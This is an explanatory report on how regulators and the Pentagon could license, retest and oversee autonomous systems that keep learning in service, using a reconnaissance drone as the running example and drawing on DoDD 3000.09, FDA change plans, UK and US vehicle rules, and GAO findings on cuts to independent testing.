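The fourth set of rules is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, as well as some less autonomous ones. The current version dates from January 2023 and is the first major update since 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The retesting clause, as reproduced in the department's guidebook, says that any further change after the first operational tests must undergo appropriate verification, validation and testing to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers should use automated tools whenever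 feasible.

The clause has specific rules for operating states, such as searching for a target or returning to base. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. A planner that only revised its energy estimates would create no new operating state, but the general requirement to test changes would still apply. Read literally, "any further changes" would include every revision the planner made after a flight. The word "appropriate" lets officials decide how much testing each change needs.

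The directive also requires the service that owns the weapon to monitor for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more tests. A new enemy tactic could therefore trigger a retest even if the weapon had not changed. But the clause sets no numerical threshold and doesn't explicitly mention learning in service. The directive would not cover an unarmed reconnaissance drone, though the guidebook recommends applying the same principles to all autonomous systems.

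The text may soon change. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews afterward.

| Rules | Changes allowed without new approval | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Those described in an authorized plan and made by its methods | Possible if the plan includes automatic changes |
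| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | Those the provider determined and documented in advance | Covered explicitly, within the documented changes |
| European and US civil aviation | No exemption for learned changes in flight behavior | No established route to approval |
| Directive 3000.09, retesting clause | Requires tests of changes, without setting a threshold for new approval | Not named, but the duties to test and monitor would apply |

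The FDA's approach would suit the simpler parts of the drone best. A plan could let the battery estimate change by up to 10 percent, require a comparison with measured battery life every 100 flights, and restore the last approved estimate if the error became too large. Reviewers could examine the update rule and try it on false readings before approving the plan. They would have to foresee a much wider range of changes to the route planner, so the plan might allow new routes only in terrain where testers had already tried the planner. Reviewers should also check that the plan requires each new version to perform as well as the original, since comparing it only with the previous version would allow small losses to accumulate.

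### Dynamic certification

The FDA's plans and the EU's rule both depend on describing changes beforehand. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes a process designed on the assumption that the description will be incomplete. A certificate would list permitted uses, each paired with a context, such as delivering packages in a suburb. Engineers and regulators would keep revising the list, so the permission could widen or narrow, as in IDA's proposal.

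Early testing takes place in a laboratory, with a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. In transitional testing, engineers put the system in difficult real or simulated conditions under close supervision to find the limits of what it can do. In confirmatory testing, they run it in its permitted contexts, with monitoring but without extra controls. Results at any stage may lead engineers to return to an earlier one and to change the design as well as the permitted contexts.

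Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that lands wherever it is when it loses its radio connection. A ground robot moves through the same streets, and the drone must not land on it. Their model divides the area into squares and uses two unknown probabilities, p₁ for losing the connection and p₂ for regaining it. At first the designers assume the two are equal, and the model gives a success rate of at least about 93 percent. If tests then show that the probabilities differ, the designers use the model to recalculate the success rate for each combination of p₁ and p₂.

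The certificate could then require p₁ to be no higher than 0.15. A suburb might meet this limit and a city might not, because concrete buildings weaken the signal. The designers could fit a better radio, add signal towers or have the drone land only on roofs. With suitable roofs, the drone could avoid the robot whatever the two probabilities were, although it might wait a very long time for a clear path.

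With this approach, operators could monitor the drone with less testing. They could measure how often the connection drops, instead of repeating hundreds of deliveries to estimate the success rate, and suspend deliveries if the drop rate rises above the limit. But this works only as long as the model is right. The 93 percent comes from a simplified grid, and operators could measure p₁ at 0.1 and still miss that the drone had learned a riskier way of landing.

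Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their process with the staged approval of drugs, which regulators first allow for limited uses and then monitor after release. They take this as proof that a staged process can work, but acknowledge that the procedures for drugs can't be copied directly. One especially important difference is that a learning drone may have changed by the time the evidence arrives, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so each year of use adds evidence about one product. Bakirtzis and colleagues also expect monitoring to decrease as people learn how the system behaves, which would be hard to justify for a drone that kept learning unless its possible changes were tightly bounded.

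The proposal would be difficult to put into practice. Bakirtzis and colleagues call for accurate simulators that can use formal models, tests that cover many contexts, and laws that define acceptable stages of deployment. They argue that engineers can keep the mathematics manageable by modeling only behavior that could lead to losses. This would save much work, but someone must first identify that behavior, and new ways to fail may emerge as the system learns.

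### Assurance that continues in service

Zheng and colleagues propose continuous assurance cases, in which field evidence can strengthen, weaken or overturn a claim. Suppose the drone's monitor brakes when its detector's estimated error exceeds a threshold set in desert tests. If the drone moves to a forest, it may still be safe, but the desert tests no longer support the threshold. The case would mark that evidence as out of date and keep unrelated evidence, such as a proof about battery limits.

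This could prevent a full retest after every change. But engineers would have to record every link between a claim and its evidence, and a missing link could leave an invalid claim in force. Zheng and colleagues say researchers still need to develop principled rules for how evidence should change over time. Until such rules exist, an authority should occasionally test the whole system, including parts that the case marks as unaffected.

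Groups of learning machines need even more data. *Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), a paper by National Security Agency staff, proposes testing them during operations. Each machine would record its position, its internal state and the commands it received in a distributed ledger, a shared log whose copies the machines keep consistent without a central computer. The ledger would also establish the order of events, which is hard to reconstruct when the machines' clocks differ. If two drones collided, investigators could find out whether one had turned before or after the other's warning arrived.

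The paper presents this as a concept to explore and reports no measured results. It also describes the obstacles. Organizations that operate together may have different data standards and permissions, test ranges may lack the necessary instruments, and suitable digital test beds may not exist or be too small. Machines in one group may also receive updates at different times. If each of 20 drones could have either of two software versions, there would be more than a million possible combinations, without counting any differences that came from learning.

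A ledger would also record faulty sensor readings just as it records correct ones. Jamming could keep the drones from sharing entries, and if a drone crashed in enemy territory before it reconnected, the most useful part of its record might be lost. An operator who wants continuous assurance for a drone therefore has to budget for storage, communications and analysts as well as test flights. If the operator can't afford them, the better choice is to freeze the planner and release tested updates on a schedule that the test range can support.

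## Who grants the license, and whether they can check the evidence

Every step in renewing a license, from reading flight logs to grounding a fleet, needs an organization with the authority and skill to do it. In his 2019 summary of IDA's proposal, Tate calls this organization "a certifying authority". He notes that military safety boards, such as the Joint Weapon and Laser Safety Working Group, already work much like one, although their activities are poorly integrated with system development and other testing. Unlike a safety board, the authority for a learning drone would also have to judge whether the drone gets its photographs.

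### Independence, access, staff and power

Officials who decide whether to grant a license should not lose money, promotion or future work if they refuse it. An office that has promised to put 200 drones into service by the end of the year is therefore a poor choice to license them, however honest its staff are.

The authority also needs the evidence itself, not just the developer's summary. Suppose the developer reports 500 approaches to poles without a collision, but every pole was dark against a pale sky. Nobody could tell this from the total. The authority's staff could use the flight records to sort the approaches by light and background, and they could use the software and its saved parameters to run approaches of their own choosing. For a drone that learns in service, they would also need the update rule and continuing records from the field.

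Reviewers need enough expertise to use that access, because a reviewer who can't read the planner's code has to rely on the developer's explanation of it. Leveson doubted that regulators could ever have enough expertise to judge a different safety argument for every system, and systems that keep learning add to that work.

Finally, the authority must be able to refuse, narrow or withdraw a license, and to penalize a developer that hides evidence. If the authority can only publish a critical report, someone else has to decide whether to act on it.

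### Three ways to approve a road vehicle

In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that each vehicle meets federal safety standards, which the government sets under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The regulator, NHTSA, doesn't approve designs before they go on sale, but it can test vehicles afterward, investigate suspected defects and order recalls. A manufacturer whose design can't meet a standard may apply for an exemption, so NHTSA reviews some vehicles in advance.

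Federal safety standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and seat belts. A driverless car can meet them and still drive badly, because they don't include a driving test for its software. NHTSA can treat dangerous driving as a defect, but it usually finds the problem only after the cars are on the road. States can add their own controls, as California does with its staged permits.

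A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, showed that regulators with the power to act may still depend on a company's reports to know what its car did. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports.

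Some licensing authorities use outside assessors. In the European Union, national authorities decide whether to approve a new type of vehicle, but they rely on designated testing organizations, called technical services, to assess it. This gives the authorities access to more specialists than they could employ. But an assessor that depends on manufacturers for its income may lose customers if it is strict. An independent adviser can also miss a fatal hazard, as QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod safety case shows. For the drone, the authority could choose the assessor itself and charge the developer a fee that does not depend on the result.

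Britain has chosen government approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, the transport secretary can authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The assessment takes account of where and in what circumstances the vehicle will drive itself. A company, called the authorized self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives and have a good reputation and sound finances. If nobody on board is responsible for taking over, the service also needs a licensed operator.

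The Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter test than comparison with the average driver. The government can demand information, issue fines, and change, suspend or withdraw an authorization. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information can face criminal charges. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to find their causes, not to assign blame.

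These powers suit a licensing authority well, but the main scheme has no track record yet. In 2025 the government planned to complete it in the second half of 2027 and to offer permits for small passenger pilots from spring 2026. Much depends on the detailed regulations and on how many engineers the government can hire.

Applied to the drone, the three models would work like this:

| | Self-certification | Outside assessment | Government approval |
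|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the drone before release | Its developer | A testing company | The authority's own staff |
| Main advantage | The developer knows the system best and can act quickly | Specialists can work for several authorities | The authority can refuse before anyone is at risk |
| Main weakness | The developer gains from a favorable answer | The assessor may depend on the developer for work | Approval may be slow, or superficial if staff are short |
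| If the planner changes in service | The developer decides whether the change matters | The assessor sees the change only if someone orders a new assessment | The authority needs field records and time to study them |

An authority can combine the models according to the risk. It might let the developer certify small changes to the battery estimate, send the detector to an outside laboratory, and keep decisions about the learning planner for itself. Someone independent of the developer should decide which changes count as small.

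### The Pentagon's independent testers

IDA designed its proposal for US defense, where the nearest thing to an independent examiner is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun exposed poor operational testing.

The office examines weapons but does not license them. According to the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the director selects programs for oversight, monitors their tests and reports on them independently. The milestone decision authority considers those reports when deciding whether a program goes ahead. To act as IDA's licensing authority, the office would need the power to limit a system's use and to withdraw permission later.

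In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions the law did not require and reduce its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in a report released on June 30, 2026. According to Military Times (2026), the order cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, a reduction of 76 percent. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 posts in January 2026, or 36 percent of the original 126. However, the table's figures for May 2025 add up to only 89 posts. It omits two directorates that the reorganization abolished, which may explain the gap.

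The number of programs under oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Not every removal reduced scrutiny. Military Times reports that some programs had finished testing, some had merged or been canceled, and the office judged that others no longer needed oversight.

Even with the shorter list, the office's workload rose from about 2.1 programs per authorized civilian post to 3.8, using the January 2026 staffing. These figures are rough because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military personnel. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Military Times mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps, and testers need that expertise to evaluate a drone that must cope with jamming.

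The reorganization also disrupted the office's access to its raw test data for about two months. IDA, the same institute that proposed licensing, managed the data, and the reorganization stopped work on its support contract. Reductions in secure workspace made classified programs harder to oversee. For a learning drone, two months without data could mean that nobody outside the program saw how its planner was changing.

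Rank affects independence too. The office lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly equal to a two-star general. Less senior staff took over as deputies in addition to their existing jobs. The director told GAO he was working to turn these roles into supervisory posts, but a junior official may still find it harder to tell a general that a popular program is not ready.

Relicensing would take far more staff time than a single approval. Suppose all 173 programs needed two reviews a year, and each review took one person six weeks. The reviews would take 2,076 weeks of work a year, slightly more than 45 people working 46 weeks each could do even if they did nothing else. The actual load would be lower because most of the programs don't learn in service and software could do some of the checking. But an authority that plans to renew licenses must still budget for reviewers as carefully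 as for test flights.

GAO found that the cuts increase the risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify a case in which the cuts had caused this. Such cases might be hard to find because fewer people are now looking for them.

### Fast-track programs and waivers

Some programs use the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and early fielding. In fiscal year 2024, the testing office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these programs. By February 2026 it oversaw 15 of about 110, according to Military Times. Staff were concerned that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these programs.

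The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created another way to avoid testing. According to the defense publication War on the Rocks, it set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The strategy also calls for the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, within 30 days of their release.

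The board cannot waive an act of Congress, such as the law requiring major weapon programs to complete initial operational testing before full production. But a small drone may not belong to a major program, and many of the rules most relevant to learning are the department's own. For example, the board may be able to waive the operational-testing manual's requirements to track retraining and repeat tests wherever no statute requires the same step. If the board waives a test, it should record who approved the waiver, what evidence is missing and when the test will take place.

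A 30-day deadline would also be short for a learning drone. In the earlier example, comparing the March and June planners in just one operating context took 34 days. The deadline applies to frontier models, which testers can run many times in parallel, but testing how crews use such a model in realistic missions still takes time.

### The missing test reports

By July 31, 2026, the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The reports had described problems in major weapon programs to Congress and the public. In the letter, members of the congressional armed services committees asked Hegseth to restore the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote the letter, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill,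 2026).

The letter cites a law that requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of any report that is classified or controlled. Sending Congress that version is different from keeping old reports on a public website, so removing them doesn't by itself prove that the office broke this law. The letter argues that Congress always intended the public to have the reports.

Some secrecy is justified, because a public list of the conditions in which the drone fails to detect wires would help an enemy as well as a safety researcher. But these reports were already unclassified, and removing them makes it harder for outsiders to compare a manufacturer's claims with independent results. A police force considering a civilian version of a military drone, for example, could have learned from a public account of its failures. Where details must stay secret, the authority can still publish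 which tests were done, who reviewed them and whether any conditions remain unresolved.

### Ten AI projects

A second GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, looked at how the Pentagon oversees AI. It counts 378 reported AI uses in the department as of February 2026. GAO surveyed officials from ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included software for identifying targets, processing surveillance and helping people make tactical decisions.

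EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will the system's outputs be monitored continuously after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the department's Responsible AI principles? | 4 said none did |

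The three officials who didn't know about monitoring are a concern because relicensing depends on records from service, and a team that hasn't planned to collect them may be unable to reconstruct them later. The officials' projects may still be monitored, however. Some projects were at an early stage, and the survey took place between June and August 2025, more than a year before GAO published it.

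GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department, so the survey doesn't show that 30 percent of all Pentagon AI projects lack a monitoring plan. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of "don't know" answers would run from about 7 to 65 percent. The four offices that had identified no operational risks might have unusually safe projects, or they might not have looked hard enough.

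According to EconoTimes, all ten parts of the department had taken at least one step toward governing their projects, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the Responsible AI principles come from a memo, not a binding department instruction (interview in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

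The Responsible AI Division, which should help these teams, had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council through which different parts of the department share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs, but officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

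The division would also be an awkward licensing authority. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. In August 2025 the department moved the division's parent office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The division can give useful advice from there, but decisions to refuse a license should come from people who do not answer to the department's technology developers.

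### Speed against scrutiny

Hegseth said the testing cuts were justified because an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. More broadly, he has said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failures when buying equipment so that troops are not left without it in a war. In January 2026 he said that moving too slowly on military AI was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend.

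This argument has some merit. Soldiers without a reconnaissance drone may have to scout on foot. Field use can also reveal problems that a test range misses, as Anduril found with jamming in Ukraine. War on the Rocks, though critical of the department's ability to evaluate AI, calls the removal of many old barriers long overdue. It reports that approval to connect a system to a government network can take 12 to 18 months. If licensing the drone took 18 months and its planner changed substantially every three months, the licensed version would be out of date by the time the license was granted.

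Critics reply that a fast program needs independent testers more, because its managers have less time to question their own work. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the 2025 cuts "reckless and damaging". Warren's office argues in its letter that the cuts endanger troops and waste money, and says that by May 2026 the department had provided no analysis to justify them.

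War on the Rocks argues that weak testing can also slow adoption, because operators stop using systems they don't trust. Its example is Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in images. In a 2024 evaluation, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven may have improved since then, but without a newer independent comparison, nobody outside the program can tell by how much.

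The answer depends partly on numbers that an independent tester could help to estimate. Suppose the drone would save two soldiers' lives a month by replacing foot patrols, and a full test would delay it by three months. The delay would lead to six deaths. Suppose also that the drone might have a fault that would kill 30 people before anyone corrected it, and that the test would certainly find the fault. If the chance of such a fault is 10 percent, the test would prevent three deaths on average, fewer than the six caused by the delay. At 40 percent, it would prevent 12. At 20 percent, the deaths prevented would equal the deaths caused by the delay.

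A narrow license changes this calculation. If half of the patrols take place over open ground, where the fault can do no harm, the authority could release the drone there at once. Delaying the rest would then lead to three deaths instead of six, and the test would be worthwhile if the chance of the fault were above 10 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why IDA's proposal doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. It lets users have part of the system early and withholds the remaining uses until someone has tested them.

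Restoring the old testing system would not be enough either. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for changing the department's test policies, including involving testers earlier, testing in repeated cycles and getting continuing input from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026, the department had not addressed any of them, according to the letter from Warren's office. Testing earlier and more often could save time, but it requires testers who are available when designers start work.

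### What became of IDA's proposal

No authority is publicly known to have adopted evidence-based licensure as a complete scheme. Three years after the original paper, Tate still described it as something a certifying authority "would" do, and expected its integration into defense purchasing to be a major cultural and organizational challenge. Many of its parts have since appeared in rules and guidance under other names, although the resemblance doesn't show that their writers took them from IDA:

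| Part of IDA's proposal | Similar current practice | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A license for stated missions and contexts | Task-based certification in the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook; California's permits; British authorizations | A standard license that covers missions, conditions, crew and control together |
| A dependability case | California's safety cases; the assurance framework by Kapusta and colleagues | A general duty to cover mission performance as well as safety |
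| Evidence from the whole of development | Integrated testing in the Pentagon's 2024 instruction | A settled way to combine different kinds of evidence |
| Access to a system's internal decisions | The operational-testing manual's rules on access to models and parameters | Proven methods for interpreting large neural networks |
| Run-time assurance | ASTM F3269 | Proof that the system also completes its missions |
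| Relicensing after change | The retesting clause for autonomous weapons; FDA change control plans | A clear threshold for new approval of a weapon that learns |

The 2024 instruction comes close to IDA's approach to evidence. Testers are supposed to use suitable results from contractors, developmental tests and military exercises, and the instruction recommends Bayesian or similar methods for combining results as they accumulate. Before using earlier data, testers must check whether later changes to hardware or software have affected it. If a drone learned after every flight, testers would have to repeat this check each time, so they would need an automated way to do it.

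In IDA's proposal, Tate wanted to eliminate the distinctions between developmental, operational and acceptance testing, and to keep collecting evidence after deployment. The department's instruction allows these stages to share data but, unlike the proposal, still requires dedicated operational tests. Keeping some separate tests is safer. Developers and operational testers can learn from the same flight, but if the developer chooses every mission and scores every result, the authority has no independent check on the evidence.

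The largest gap is that no single body is responsible for the license throughout the drone's service. In the Pentagon, the testing office reports on performance, safety boards examine hazards, the AI office issues guidance, and the milestone decision authority approves the program. Each can do its job properly without anyone comparing the June planner with the evidence that justified the March license.
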